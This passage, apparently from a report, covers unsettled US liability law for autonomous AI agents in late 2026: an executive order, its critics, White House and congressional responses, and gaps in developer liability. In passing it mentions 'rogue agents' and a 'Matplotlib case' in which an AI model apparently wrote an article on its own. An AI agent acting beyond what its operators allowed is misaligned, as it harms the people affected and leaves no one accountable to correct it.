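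US law was still unsettled in late 2026. An executive order of 2 June directs the Attorney General to prioritize criminal cases involving the misuse of AI, but Forkast's *Who is the defendant when an AI agent acts autonomously* criticizes the order for assuming that a human wields the agent as a tool. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that in October the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules and Congress was drafting bills. Experts warned that existing law might not cover rogue agents.

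On 2 December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still saw essential gaps in liability, especially for AI model developers. In the Matplotlib case, that developer would be the company whose model wrote the article. Nobody has publicly identified that company.
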